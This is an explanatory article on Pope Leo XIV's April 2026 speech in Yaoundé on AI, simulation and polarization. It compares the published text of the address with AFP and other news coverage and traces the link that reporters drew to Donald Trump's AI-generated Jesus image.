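# Pope Leo XIV's April 2026 Speech in Yaoundé on AI, Truth and Mining

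## What happened in Yaoundé on 17 April 2026?

On 17 April 2026 Pope Leo XIV spoke to students and staff of the Catholic University of Central Africa in Yaoundé, the capital of Cameroon. Most of the address concerned the purpose of a Catholic university. Midway through, he warned that life among digital simulations weakens people's judgement, closes them into bubbles and so spreads polarization, conflict, fear and violence. He also condemned the damage that the pursuit of raw materials and rare earths does in Africa. Rare earths are seventeen metallic elements used in magnets, lasers and electronics, and they do not include cobalt, coltan, copper or lithium. News agencies linked the speech to Leo's dispute with Donald Trump, who had posted an AI-generated image of himself as a Jesus-like figure five days earlier.

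### The pope and the rank of his speech

Leo, born Robert Prevost in Chicago, was elected on 8 May 2025 and is the first pope from the United States. He is an Augustinian who worked as a missionary in Peru in the 1980s and was bishop of Chiclayo there from 2015 to 2023. Two days after his election, he told the cardinals that he had taken his name mainly from Leo XIII, whose 1891 letter *Rerum Novarum* ("Of New Things") dealt with labour in the first industrial revolution. He said AI was part of another industrial revolution.

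*Rerum Novarum* was a papal encyclical, which the priest Joseph Parisi describes in *What exactly is an encyclical?* (2026) as a pastoral letter to the whole Church. Encyclicals are not infallible in themselves, he adds in the Diocese of Gary's reprint (2026), but Catholics must acknowledge their authority and "strive to humbly assent". In its 1964 constitution on the Church, the Second Vatican Council told Catholics to gauge a pope's intention from the kind of document, how often he repeats a teaching and his manner of speaking. By the first of these tests, the Yaoundé address, a speech to one university, ranks well below an encyclical. Leo's formal teaching on AI came a month later in his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*. He signed it on 15 May, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, and the Holy See Press Office (2026) published it on 25 May.

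### The journey and the day

Leo gave the speech halfway through his third journey outside Italy, an eleven-day tour of four African countries. The table is based on the official itinerary, the Holy See Press Office's *Apostolic Journey of Pope Leo XIV* (2026).

| Dates | Country | Main stops |
|---|---|---|
| 13–15 April | Algeria | Algiers, with the Great Mosque; Annaba, the ancient Hippo, where St Augustine was bishop |
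| 15–18 April | Cameroon | Yaoundé; Bamenda, for a peace meeting; Douala |
| 18–21 April | Angola | Luanda, Muxima, Saurimo |
| 21–23 April | Equatorial Guinea | Malabo, Mongomo, Bata |

The programme included ten addresses and eight homilies, according to Radio Sapientia's *Pope Leo XIV to Embark on 11-Day Apostolic Journey* (2026). Catholic Connect's *Pope Leo XIV* (2026) reports that the Vatican's spokesman, Matteo Bruni, told journalists beforehand to expect peace, migration, the environment and young people among the themes.

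On the morning of 17 April, Leo flew from Yaoundé to Douala, the country's commercial centre, to celebrate Mass beside the Japoma stadium. About 120,000 people came. The Vatican had expected as many as 600,000, and Cameroonian organisers suggested that closed roads and security limits had kept many away, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in *Pope urges Africa's youth to resist dual temptations of migration and corruption*. Leo then visited a Catholic hospital and flew back to Yaoundé, where he was due at the university campus at 5:30 pm.

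### The university

The bishops of Central Africa founded the university in 1989, after an agreement between the Holy See and Cameroon. It serves Cameroon, the Central African Republic, Congo-Brazzaville, Gabon, Equatorial Guinea and Chad. Its motto is "In the service of truth and justice".

Sources disagree on how many students the university has. The National Catholic Register's *Pope Tells Catholic University Students in Cameroon to 'Search for Truth'* (2026) gives more than 2,000. Courtney Mares's *Pope Leo tells African students AI revolution risks changing 'our very relationship with truth'* (2026) gives about 5,000, citing students at the event. The rector, Thomas Bienvenu Tchoungui, gave a figure of about 8,000, with 1,152 lecturers and ten campuses in four countries, according to Strathmore University's *Pope Leo urges universities to lead anti-corruption fight* (2026). His figure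 is probably the best for the whole network. The National Catholic Register also gives 8,000 as the attendance that evening, so a reporter may have confused enrolment with attendance.

### What the listeners had lived through

Cameroon has about 30 million people, more than 60 per cent of them under 25. Its president, Paul Biya, was 93 at the time of the visit and had ruled since 1982. Since 2017, separatists in the two English-speaking regions, the North-West and the South-West, have fought government forces for an independent state, angered by what they see as neglect by a French-speaking government. The war has killed at least 6,000 people and driven nearly half a million from their homes, according to United Nations figures in BBC News' *Can the world's oldest president keep his title* (2025). Leo had spent the previous day in Bamenda, which is in the North-West.

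Emigration affected the students more directly. The graduate Vanina Nzekui told BBC News that young people leave because they see no chance of "becoming somebody" at home, where older people hold all the positions. Unemployment figures for Cameroon vary with the definition used. The International Organization for Migration counts nearly 40 per cent of people aged 15 to 35 as unemployed, while the World Bank's general rate is 3.5 per cent. The lower rate obscures the extent of informal work, which employs 57 per cent of the labour force aged 18 to 35. The Philadelphia Inquirer, citing the Ministry of Higher Education, reported that about a third of the doctors who graduated in 2023 left the country. Leo had already raised corruption on his first day in Cameroon, when he told Biya in person that the country must break its "chains of corruption".

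The visit also came six months after the disputed election of 12 October 2025. Official results gave Biya an eighth term with 53.7 per cent, against 35.2 per cent for Issa Tchiroma Bakary, a former minister who had already claimed victory. The Constitutional Council had kept the opposition leader Maurice Kamto off the ballot. African Union and regional observers judged the vote largely in line with international standards, but domestic monitors disagreed. At least 48 people died as security forces put down the protests that followed. Some protesters attacked police and looted, and at least three gendarmes died in the violence, according to International IDEA's *Cameroon* (2025). Tchiroma had fled into exile by December, as DW reported in *Why Biya's victory damages Cameroon's electoral integrity* (2025).

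On 4 April 2026, parliament voted 200 to 18 to create the post of vice president, whose holder would take over if Biya died, resigned or became incapacitated. The government promised continuity, while the opposition saw a further concentration of power, according to Reuters' *Cameroon approves role of vice president to 93-year-old Biya* (2026). The law is dated 14 April, the day before Leo landed. EconoTimes' *Cameroon's Law Gives Biya Choice Over Vice President and Succession* (2026) reported that Biya had still not appointed anyone by mid-October.

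AI played a visible part in that election. Biya opened his campaign while on a private stay in Europe, and instead of holding a rally, his team released a two-minute video made partly with AI. It showed idealised crowds, simulated backdrops and a president livelier than in his recent public appearances. Many viewers noticed this use of synthetic media (text, images, sound or video made by AI) and objected. *Cameroon's Biya launches AI-powered re-election bid* (Amindeh Blaise Atabong, 2025) includes some of their reactions, among them a Facebook comment that a campaign unable to show real pictures had a problem. According to BBC News, the backlash made Biya hurry north to address a real crowd in Maroua.

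Other fakes were made to deceive. In June 2025 a YouTube channel based in the United States posted an AI-generated report that soldiers had overthrown Biya, and it drew more than 530,000 views before YouTube removed it, according to Dubawa's *Viral video claiming Cameroon President Paul Biya has been overthrown in coup* (2025). Parties including the opposition Social Democratic Front circulated AI images of large crowds at their events, though the source for this, the OECD's *AI-Generated Disinformation Used in 2025 Cameroon Presidential Election* (2025), is a machine-written summary of press reports. *The Evolving Role of Deepfakes in Shaping Gendered Disinformation Targeting Women* (2026), by Bonnita Nyamwire and Neema Iyer, describes false results and AI-made campaign images mixing with genuine messages on WhatsApp and Facebook. It also documents a campaign against women in politics, one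 of whom left the race to escape the abuse. AI wasn't needed for any of the attacks it lists for Cameroon, which are rumours of affairs and embezzlement and jibes about clothes or marriage.

Hate speech rose as well. In an interview for Kimeng Hilton's *Almost 9,000 Fake Social Media Accounts Have Been Closed* (2025), the head of the state internet agency spoke of a surge before the vote. The territorial administration minister threatened to prosecute anyone who spread hate speech, fake news or calls for insurrection, and the government planned closer surveillance of the internet, as ITWeb Africa reported in *Online hate speech, fake news on Cameroon's radar as election looms*. Officials facing a contested election had their own reasons to police what people wrote, but the civil society group ADISI-Cameroon gave their account some support. It found misleading, partisan and hateful content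 on a larger scale than in 2018. It blamed algorithms that push popular posts further and wider internet access, which grew from 11 per cent of the population in 2017 to 43.9 per cent in 2024, according to Liengu Etaka Esong's *Disinformation Surge* (2025).

Many people then lost internet access in an outage that began on 22 October, the day the Constitutional Council rejected the last petitions against the vote. The outage reached Yaoundé and Douala, as Africanews reported in *Internet blackout deepens tensions after disputed election in Cameroon* (2025). The next day, the monitoring group NetBlocks confirmed a significant disruption and warned that it might limit coverage of events on the ground, according to Reuters' *Cameroon's Internet access disrupted as election protests continue* (2025). The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the restriction was deliberate.

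In November 2025, Christopher Fomunyoh wrote in *Cameroon's Election Casts a Long Shadow* that the vote was pushing the country towards violence and "extreme polarization". Political scientists call dislike and distrust of people on the other political side affective polarization, as distinct from disagreement about policy. Cameroon had many reasons for such distrust that had nothing to do with AI. The separatist war, for example, began when about one person in nine was online.

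### The meeting and the address

Leo first inaugurated a statue of St Augustine at the campus entrance, as Eulalia Amabo reported in *Catholic University* (2026). The meeting took place in an open-air pavilion hung with the papal yellow and white. A choir sang a hymn written for the occasion. The rector then announced that the teaching hospital under construction would be named after Leo, and he asked the pope to intercede with the Cameroonian state for permission to open a faculty of medicine and pharmacy. The minister of higher education was among the officials who came to welcome the pope.

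The only printed record of the students' testimonies is an outline in James O'Reilly's *Pope calls for curbing corruption through education* (2026). The students thanked their teachers and families for a good education in a region with serious security and economic troubles, and they hoped the visit would bring scholarships and better buildings. The outline does not mention AI.

The Holy See Press Office published the full text of the address the same day as part of *Meeting with university students and staff* (2026). It has sixteen paragraphs after the salutation. Leo begins by describing the university as a community that searches for truth together. He quotes John Henry Newman, the nineteenth-century English cardinal, and an encyclical of Pope Francis to argue that faith keeps scientists open to reality. He says a nation's greatness depends on more than natural resources and wealthy institutions,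 because no society flourishes without upright consciences. He also locates discernment in the conscience. In Catholic usage, discernment is the trained ability to judge what is true and right in a particular case. After the passage on technology, he addresses the students as future officials and professionals. He calls the wish to emigrate understandable but asks them to use their knowledge to serve their own country first. He repeats that faith and reason support each other, and he tells the professors to teach integrity by example, since Africa must get free of "the scourge of corruption". That line drew cheers and applause, according to Mares. He closes by calling humility the principal virtue of a university community.

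The digital revolution, mining and AI take up three paragraphs, the eighth to the tenth, or about a fifth of the whole. The argument about AI in them has five steps:

1. Digital environments built to persuade make real encounter seem unnecessary. Encounter, in Catholic usage, means meeting another person as a person, with openness to what differs from oneself.
2. Simulation, the digital imitation of people, contact and events that comes to stand in for the real thing, becomes normal, and discernment weakens.
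3. Social ties close into bubbles, circles whose members rarely meet outside people or views.
4. People feel threatened by difference and lose the habit of dialogue.
5. Polarization, conflict, fear and violence spread.

The words "artificial intelligence" occur once in the published text. *Pope Leo XIV's visit* (2026), an account of the evening from Icam, the university's engineering partner, covers truth, conscience, the example of teachers and the temptation to emigrate, but does not mention AI.

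## What exactly did he say about AI, and did the news reports get it right?

In the published text, Leo warns that people who live among simulations gradually judge less well, withdraw into bubbles and come to feel threatened by outsiders. The news agencies quoted most of his words accurately. But a widely reprinted Agence France-Presse (AFP) report includes a sentence that is not in the published English text, and one version of that sentence makes his warning about deliberate misuse of AI. AFP also presented his remark on corruption as being about the mining industry, which he was not discussing at that point.

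### The published wording

The passage has twenty sentences in three paragraphs, and the first three sentences are about moral values rather than technology. Leo says that the values that once guided community life are eroding, in Cameroon as elsewhere, and that people now casually approve of practices they once thought unacceptable. He attributes this partly to social change, economic pressure and politics. He then turns to the digital revolution, which he presents as something a society with weakened values must now deal with.

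He begins his remarks on AI with encouragement, saying that Christians, and young African Catholics especially, must not be afraid of "new things". The National Catholic Register points out that the phrase refers to *Rerum Novarum*. He then says the university can form "pioneers of a new humanism" in the digital revolution, which seems to mean people who keep human beings at the centre of technical change.

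The sixth sentence is the one about mining. Leo says Africa knows the attractions of the digital revolution but also its "darker side", the environmental and social devastation that comes from "the relentless pursuit of raw materials and rare earths". He links this damage to the digital revolution as a whole and has not yet mentioned AI. He does not name any mine, company or country.

"Rare earths" may also be narrower than what he meant. The Vatican's Arabic version, Leo XIV's *كلمة قداسة البابا لاون الرابع عشر في اللقاء مع العالم الأكاديمي* (2026), uses an expression closer to "rare metals" or "rare minerals", and a shortened Croatian version, Leo XIV's *Susret sa sveučilišnim svijetom na Katoličkom sveučilištu Srednje Afrike*, uses "rare metals". Rare earths are a fixed list that doesn't include cobalt or coltan, but a speaker might use "rare metals", a loose everyday term, to cover them.

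"Do not look the other way," he tells the students, and he calls facing the damage a service to truth and to humanity. He ends the paragraph by warning that without a demanding effort in education, people will mistake passive adaptation to "dominant paradigms" for competence, and the loss of freedom for progress.

In the next sentence, Leo gives AI as a further reason for that kind of education. He says AI systems increasingly shape how people think and the social settings they live in. He therefore considers technical skill insufficient and says students also need a humanistic formation that exposes "the logic behind economics", embedded biases, and the forms of power that shape how people perceive reality. In English, the first phrase sounds like a remark about economic theory. The Arabic and Croatian versions refer to economic logic instead, as does the English translation of a Vatican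 News report, Rogacin's *Pope at Catholic University* (2026). Leo probably meant the commercial interests behind the technology.

Leo then says that digital environments are "structured to persuade" and that they optimize interaction so far that a real encounter becomes superfluous. "Optimize" is an engineer's word for adjusting a system until it scores as high as possible on some measure, though Leo does not say which measure. As a result, he says, the "otherness" of people in the flesh is lost, by which he seems to mean their capacity to be different from what one expects or wants, and relationships shrink to "functional responses". He names no product, but the functional responses suggest chatbots and the bubbles he mentions later suggest social media. "Digital environments" is broad enough to cover both.

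He breaks off to tell the students, "you, however, are real persons!" He says that creation too has a body, a breath and a life, and quotes St Paul's letter to the Romans, in which creation groans and suffers. With this verse he returns to the material world in a paragraph about digital life, three sentences after describing encounters without bodies. The verse may also allude to the mining damage in the previous paragraph, but he does not say so.

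The third paragraph contains steps 2 to 5 of Leo's argument. He says that when simulation becomes the norm, it weakens the capacity for discernment. Social bonds then close into "self-referential circuits" that no longer expose people to reality, and people live in bubbles "impermeable to one another". They feel threatened by anyone different and lose the habit of encounter and dialogue. "In this way," he says, "polarization, conflict, fear and violence spread." He adds that people's relationship with truth is itself changing, so more is at stake than the risk of error.

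Leo's phrase "when simulation becomes the norm" could describe the present or a future that people can still avoid, but the sentences after it are in the present tense, as if the change were under way. He also never says outright in the published text that AI causes violence. He mentions AI at the start of the second paragraph and polarization near the end of the third, and speaks of digital environments and simulation in between. Readers can reasonably take the whole sequence to be about AI, but they have to make that connection themselves.

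### The sentence that only AFP reported

AFP's report, which ran in at least two versions, makes the connection explicit. The longer version, by Clement Melki and Guillaume Gerard, appeared on the site of the South African broadcaster eNCA as *Pope slams AI abuse after Trump's Jesus post*. A shorter one ran in Nigeria as Channels TV's *Pope Condemns Use Of AI To Fuel 'Polarisation, Conflict, Fear and Violence'* (2026). In both, Leo says that AI systems pose a bigger challenge than people realise. He sees not only the arrival of new tools but also "the gradual replacement of reality by its simulation".

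That sentence is the strongest claim about AI that anyone attributed to him that day, but it is not in the Holy See Press Office's English text. In the published text, he says that simulation weakens people's judgement of reality, whereas AFP quotes him as saying that AI systems replace reality with simulation.

The sentence appears in The Standard's *Pope condemns use of AI to fuel conflict, fear* (2026) in Kenya and in The Daily Tribune's *Pope condemns use of AI to fuel 'polarisation, conflict, fear and violence'* in Bahrain. The Inquirer's *Pope slams AI abuse after Trump's Jesus post* in the Philippines and Hong Kong's public broadcaster RTHK (2026) also carried AFP's reporting. Because all four outlets reprinted the same agency, they count as one source.

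There are fair reasons to think AFP did not invent the sentence. The agency put it in quotation marks in both versions, and its quotations on polarization and truth match the published text apart from British spelling. Leo had also expressed the idea before, in a January message that described AI systems as "simulating human voices and faces", along with wisdom, empathy and friendship (Holy See Press Office, 2026). Finally, the published text does not mention simulation before the phrase "When simulation becomes the norm", and the sentence would introduce the idea if it came just before that phrase.

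Several reports lack the sentence, but this is weaker evidence that Leo didn't say it than it may seem. Mares quoted the third paragraph almost whole for OSV News, an American Catholic agency, without anything like it. Rogacin quotes lines from either side of the likely place but not the sentence itself. CCR Nigeria's *'Form Leaders Dedicated to Serving the Common Good', Pope Leo XIV* goes straight from "real persons" to simulation as the norm. But a reporter working from the published text would have missed anything Leo added when he spoke, and reporters also cut for brevity. The Croatian version lacks the sentence too, but it is an abridgement, and its editor also cut the lines about bubbles and about feeling threatened by difference. The Arabic version doesn't help settle the question, because a digital copy of it loses several lines at a page break at exactly this point.

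The language Leo spoke in matters because the English text may be a translation. No report of the evening names the language. The introduction to the Holy See Press Office's Italian bulletin, *Viaggio Apostolico di Sua Santità Leone XIV* (2026), lists the welcome, the testimonies and the music, but not the language of the speech. The Associated Press (AP), in a story that Newsday (2026) carried, notes that Leo preached in French and English in Douala that morning, but does not give the language of his university speech.

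The original seems to have been in French. A footnote in the Arabic version cites a French edition of John Henry Newman's *The Idea of a University*, an odd choice for a translator working from English or Italian. In the official English, Africa "must be freed" from corruption, but AFP and the video agency Rome Reports both have "needs to be freed", and the Arabic has the same sense. The Rome Reports story, written by O'Reilly, also differs from the official English in other quotations. The simplest explanation is that AFP and Rome Reports each translated the corruption line from another language. AFP seems to have used the official English for some quotations and its own translation for others, so it could well have translated a sentence that the official English lacks.

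Leo may have added the sentence as he spoke. It may have been in an advance copy but cut before publication, or it may be in the original text but missing from the English translation. AFP may also have mistakenly presented a paraphrase as a quotation. The sentence is more likely genuine than not, but the evidence does not prove it. A recording would show whether he said it, and the text in its original language would show whether he or his staff had written it down. Until one of them settles the matter, anyone using the quotation should attribute it to AFP's account of the speech.

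AFP's quotation has a second problem, whether or not the disputed sentence is real. AFP follows "replacement of reality by its simulation" directly with "In this way, polarisation, conflict, fear and violence spread". In the published text, "in this way" refers to people who feel threatened by difference and have lost the habit of dialogue. If the disputed sentence stood where it fits best, AFP skipped four sentences without marking the cut. Those sentences contained steps 2 to 4 (weaker discernment, closed circles and fear of the stranger). Without them, AFP's readers saw a much cruder claim, that simulation leads straight to violence, and learned little about how Leo thought this happens.

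### Deliberate misuse and a gradual effect

The shorter AFP report opens with Leo's warning against "the use of AI to fan" polarization, conflict, fear and violence. The headlines in Nigeria, Kenya and Bahrain use almost the same phrase, with "fuel" instead of "fan". This wording implies that the people using AI want the conflict, so a reader would picture propagandists, or someone making fake videos to start a riot.

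Leo's address doesn't mention fake images, propaganda or election campaigns, although his listeners had seen fakes of that kind during the 2025 election. His argument does involve intention, since somebody structures digital environments to persuade and somebody holds the "forms of power" he wants students to recognise. But as he describes it, these people aim to persuade, and polarization results from the way everyone else comes to live.

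The two readings call for different responses. A government can counter deliberate misuse by prosecuting offenders or removing their posts. Neither step would do much about the process described in the published text, which could continue even if nobody posted fakes. Leo's own answer, in the next paragraph of the speech, is education. He says the Catholic university must form "minds capable of discernment".

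The longer AFP report is closer to what Leo said. Melki and Gerard write that he warned that the AI boom "could fuel" conflict, fear and violence, which describes an effect and doesn't imply a plot. The phrase "AI abuse" in eNCA's headline for the report makes that distinction somewhat less clear. The Daily Tribune ran the longer report under the "use of AI to fuel" headline, so its readers saw both interpretations together.

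AFP also changed the tone of his opening. In the Channels TV copy, Leo "conceded" that Christians must not be afraid of new things, as if granting a point to the other side. In the published text, this is the first thing he tells the students about the digital revolution, before any criticism of it. The Channels TV copy also omits the quotation marks around "new things", which loses the hint at *Rerum Novarum*.

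### The misplaced line on corruption

The change to his remark on corruption is clearer, because the published text confirms it. According to the shorter AFP report, Leo said Africa needed to be freed from the scourge of corruption, "taking aim at a graft-riddled mining industry" from which foreign powers, above all China, profit while local people suffer. According to the longer report, he demanded an end to corruption in that industry.

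In the published text, the mining sentence is in the eighth paragraph and the corruption line is in the fifteenth, which begins "Dear professors" and contains the appeal to teach integrity by example. Leo says there that young people should learn during their studies, from the moral rigour and selflessness of their educators, that corruption needs to end. He does not mention mining or China in that paragraph, and he does not mention "foreign powers" anywhere in the address.

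AFP itself connected mining to the corruption Leo wants Africa freed from, then presented that connection as his aim. It is reasonable to think he would include corruption in mining, and AFP's reporters may have been thinking of the rest of the journey. Their longer report has the subheading "No to 'plunder'". The quoted word does not occur in the university address, but Leo may have used it elsewhere. At the university, Leo was speaking to professors and future officials, for whom a demand to be honest is less comfortable than an attack on foreign mining interests.

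At least one rewritten account attributed the agency's background material to the pope. The shorter AFP report includes several paragraphs, in the reporters' voice, on cobalt and the fighting in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo. *Pope Warns of AI Risks, Mining Impact*, from the African broadcaster News Central, says Leo "pointed out" that global powers and technology companies take the profits while African nations bear the damage. It also wrongly lists cobalt as a rare earth. Leo mentioned neither cobalt nor technology companies in the published text.

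### What each report put first

News agencies write for editors who may print only the opening paragraphs, so the opening strongly affects what readers think a speech was about. The main reports that evening had sharply different openings.

| Report | Subject it put first | Place of AI |
|---|---|---|
| AFP, longer version (eNCA) | AI as a source of conflict, and Trump's image | First |
| AFP, shorter version (Channels TV) | Use of AI to spread conflict; damage from rare-earth mining | First |
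| AP (Newsday) | Emigration and corruption | Last |
| OSV News (Mares) | AI and humanity's relationship with truth | First |
| EWTN News (National Catholic Register) | Newman, faith and the search for truth | Midway |
| Rome Reports (O'Reilly) | Corruption, in the headline | Absent |

AP's emphasis on emigration and corruption makes sense for a story that covered the whole day. Its reporters combined the address with the Mass in Douala and linked both to Cameroon's old president and young population. But the story is a lopsided account of the address itself, because the published text has one paragraph on emigration and little more than a sentence on corruption, compared with three paragraphs in the digital passage. AP's one-sentence summary of the AI argument is still among the best. In AP's summary, digital environments replace human encounters, and people resort to self-referential bubbles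 where polarization, conflict and fear can spread. This includes the middle of the argument, which AFP left out. AP also placed the corruption line directly before Leo's remark that natural resources don't make a nation great, although nine paragraphs separate them in the text. It drew no conclusion about mining from the pairing.

OSV News and AFP both opened with AI but produced very different stories. Mares, writing for OSV News, leads with Leo's closing point about truth, quotes the steps in order, and reports that he was asking Catholic universities to do something. AFP's longer version names Trump in its first sentence and calls the address "his speech on AI". Its readers would have thought the event was mainly part of a quarrel between two Americans, with the university only as the setting.

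The report from EWTN News, the news service of an American Catholic broadcaster, best reflects the balance of the whole address, which was mostly about what a Catholic university is for. But it too contains a small error, because it introduces the simulation passage as a warning against "superficial misunderstandings of this new digital tool". Leo was instead concerned with what happens to people who live in digital environments, however well they understand them.

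Other outlets emphasized different parts of the speech. Aleteia's *Africa, education, living in bubbles, and hope* (2026) opened with free consciences and the appeal not to emigrate, and did not mention AI until the end of its introduction. The Irish site Gript led with emigration, a charged subject in the countries where migrants arrive. In Italy, Spuntoni's *Leone XIV in Camerun* (2026) called the address one of the deepest of the journey and put truth in the headline. It quoted the line about a new humanism in the digital revolution but never mentioned AI. In Cameroon, Amabo began with Leo's call to the students to use their knowledge for the common good.

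## Was he answering Donald Trump and his AI-generated image?

Leo was probably not answering Trump. He mentions neither Trump nor any image in the published text, and he had been warning about simulation since January, well before Trump posted the AI-generated picture. AFP linked the speech to the picture, which Trump had posted five days earlier. The day after the speech, Leo complained that reporters were treating his words in Africa as replies to Trump. But his only example was a speech he had given in Bamenda, so his complaint is weaker evidence about the Yaoundé speech than several news reports implied.

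### How the dispute began

The quarrel began over the war in Iran. The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February 2026, and the next day Leo appealed to all sides to halt "the spiral of violence" (Good Morning America, *Trump shares image of Jesus embracing him*, 2026). His language sharpened as the war went on, and on Palm Sunday, 29 March, he said that God "does not listen to the prayers of those who wage war". Many people took this as a rebuke of Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, who had cited scripture to justify "overwhelming violence" against enemies (Brooks, Coster and Ax, *Trump’s AI image of himself as Jesus-like figure*, 2026). Leo also urged Trump by name to find an "off-ramp" from the war, though popes rarely name a president.

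On 7 April Trump threatened that a whole "civilization will die tonight" unless Iran reopened the Strait of Hormuz. *Pope Leo plays down rift with Trump, doubles down on peace* (Martin, 2026) reports that Leo called the threat "truly unacceptable" and asked whether it broke international law. Four days later, at a prayer service in St Peter's Basilica, Leo said that a "delusion of omnipotence" was fuelling the war. American and Iranian negotiators had begun face-to-face talks in Pakistan the same day, during a fragile ceasefire, according to the AP report *Trump refuses to apologize to the Pope* (Weissert, Boak and Winfield, 2026).

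Trump hit back at Leo in a long Truth Social post on the night of Sunday 12 April, while flying from Florida to Washington. He called Leo "WEAK on Crime, and terrible for Foreign Policy" and said he did not want a pope who thought it was acceptable for Iran to have a nuclear weapon. The National Catholic Reporter (2026) points out that Leo had never taken that position. Trump also claimed that the cardinals had chosen Leo only because they thought an American would be best able to deal with him. It was already Monday in Rome, which probably explains why Leo and some Catholic reporters date the attack to 13 April, the first day of the African journey.

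### The picture and the people it offended

Shortly after that post, Trump published the image, which imitates a painting. Trump wears a long white robe with a red cloak and holds a glowing orb in one hand. His other hand rests on the forehead of a man lying in what looks like a hospital bed, and light shines from where they touch. Several admirers watch, including a nurse, a soldier and a praying woman. The background shows the Statue of Liberty, fireworks, eagles, an American flag and a fighter jet.

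The post stayed up for more than twelve hours and disappeared late on Monday morning, 13 April. Trump gave no details about its removal. He told reporters that he had posted the picture himself, that he "thought it was me as a doctor", and that it had to do with the Red Cross. He said only the "fake news" could see Jesus in it. Nothing in the picture refers to the Red Cross, and the clothes are from Jesus's time, not a modern hospital, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump post appearing to depict him as Jesus removed amid backlash* observed. The nurse and the bed are about the only details that support his account.

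Vice President JD Vance, a Catholic convert, gave a different explanation on Fox News, saying that Trump had posted a joke and removed it when he realised that many people did not understand his humour. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, since Trump could not have been joking about being Jesus if he thought the picture showed a doctor. Trump told reporters the same Monday that he had "nothing to apologize for" over his attack on Leo, and that he was only responding to a pope who had gone public first.

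Trump's religious supporters had mostly put up with his attack on the pope, but the picture angered some of them, who called it blasphemy, the sin of showing contempt or irreverence towards God. Christians believe that Jesus is God, so a picture of a politician in his place, healing the sick by touch, gives a man the honour that belongs to God. Megan Basham, a conservative Protestant writer, called the post "OUTRAGEOUS blasphemy" and told Trump to ask forgiveness of the American people and then of God. Brilyn Hollyhand, a former co-chair of the Republican National Committee's youth council, wrote, "Faith is not a prop." Michael Knowles, a Catholic podcaster who usually backs Trump, wanted the picture taken down "no matter the intent", so even the doctor explanation would not have satisfied him.

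Some of Trump's most loyal followers had portrayed him in almost messianic terms for years without this kind of protest. An anonymous administration official told The Philadelphia Inquirer that other people do it for him at rallies, "but when you do it yourself, … it's sacrilegious at best". The official expected the outrage to fade within days, as it often had before.

Trump had already infuriated many Catholics in May 2025, after the death of Pope Francis, by posting an AI-generated picture of himself as pope. Evangelicals had less reason to mind because they do not recognise the pope's authority. The 2026 picture used the figure of Jesus, whom all Christians worship, which helps explain why the anger spread much further. Even Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, condemned the "desecration of Jesus" and defended the pope.

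### From Algiers to Bamenda

Leo's first chance to respond came on the morning of 13 April, on the plane to Algeria. The official text, the Holy See Press Office's *Greeting of the Holy Father to Journalists During the Flight to Algiers* (2026), is a short welcome about St Augustine, bridges and peace that doesn't mention Trump. Reporters on board gave his well-known reply in slightly different words. Brooks and colleagues quote him as having "no fear" of the Trump administration, while Weissert and colleagues have "I'm not afraid".

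He also told AP that anyone who put his message on the same plane as the president's had misunderstood the Gospel, and that he would go on speaking against war. He said he was not directly attacking Trump or anyone else. The AI-generated image was still online then, because it was the middle of the night in Washington, but none of these quotations is about it. Perhaps nobody asked him about it, or he had not seen it. His quarrel with Trump that morning was about war and the role of a pope.

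In Algiers later that day, he denounced "neocolonial" powers that violate international law, without naming the United States. On 14 April, at a conference of young conservatives in Georgia, Vance advised the pope to "be careful when he talks about matters of theology" and appealed to the Church's long tradition of thought on just wars. The American bishops answered the next day through Bishop James Massa, who chairs their committee on doctrine. He said that a pope speaking as pastor of the whole Church is preaching the Gospel and "not merely offering opinions on theology".

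Also on 15 April, Trump shared a second picture, which shows Jesus with an arm around Trump's shoulder in front of an American flag. It was a screenshot of someone else's post, and Good Morning America describes it as possibly AI-generated. "The Radical Left Lunatics might not like this," Trump wrote, "but I think it is quite nice!!!" He had also shared old posts in which Leo, then Robert Prevost, criticised Trump and Vance.

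On 16 April, in the cathedral at Bamenda, Leo gave the speech that most people outside Cameroon heard as his answer to Trump. He said the region had "suffered so greatly" (Holy See Press Office, *Meeting for Peace with the Community of Bamenda*, 2026). The separatist war there has its roots in the colonial division of the country between France and Britain. The English-speaking regions joined French Cameroon after a vote in 1961 (PBS, 2026).

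Leo said that the world was "being ravaged by a handful of tyrants" but that a multitude of supportive brothers and sisters held it together. He said woe to those who manipulate religion and the name of God for military, economic or political gain. He also spoke of "masters of war" who find billions for killing and nothing for healing or schools. AESI's *Holy See Diplomacy and Peace Process* (2026) quotes him on those who "rob your land of its resources" and put much of the profit into weapons, which makes most sense as a remark about Africa.

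Reporters abroad, however, connected the remarks to Trump. Reuters called them "unusually forceful" and noted that they came days after Trump's attack, and RTÉ's *Pope Leo decries 'handful of tyrants' ravaging the world* (2026) used almost the same sentence. The New York Times put "Amid Standoff With Trump" in its headline. Dawn's *‘Handful of tyrants’ ravaging world peace, says pope* (2026) said that Leo had abandoned his earlier restraint since the tour began. So reporters were already used to interpreting his remarks as responses to Trump when he arrived at the university the following evening.

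### What Leo said on the plane to Angola

On 18 April, Leo told journalists on his flight to Luanda that "a certain narrative" had not been accurate in every respect. He said much of the coverage since Trump's remarks had been "more commentary on commentary". As an example, he cited his Bamenda talk, which he said was ready two weeks earlier, well before Trump had commented on him. People had still treated it as an attempt to debate Trump again, he said, "which is not in my interest at all".

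In the transcript published by the Holy See Press Office, Pope Leo says that his Bamenda speech was prepared in advance, but he does not say this of his other speeches. He mentions the university only to say how pleased he was with the new monument to St Augustine. Most reports based on the transcript make a broader claim. Mares (2026), in *Pope Leo XIV rejects media ‘narrative’ his Africa remarks targeted Trump*, writes that his "speeches", in the plural, were two weeks old. Catholic News Service's *Peace appeals in Africa were not aimed at Trump, pope says* extends the claim to everything he had said in Algeria and Cameroon. Cernuzio (2026), a reporter for the Vatican's own news service, writes in *Pope* that Leo clarified that his speeches were prepared weeks in advance.

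His denial about Bamenda is also limited. Martin reports him as saying that the "tyrants" remark was not aimed at Trump, but Leo actually said that he had prepared the talk before Trump attacked him and had no interest in a debate. He did not say who the tyrants were. The talk dates from about 4 April, two weeks before the flight, when the war was five weeks old and he had already condemned the prayers of those who wage it. That date rules out a reply to Trump's insults, but it leaves open whether the American government was among the powers he had in mind when he wrote about war and the misuse of God's name.

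### The case for a link with Yaoundé

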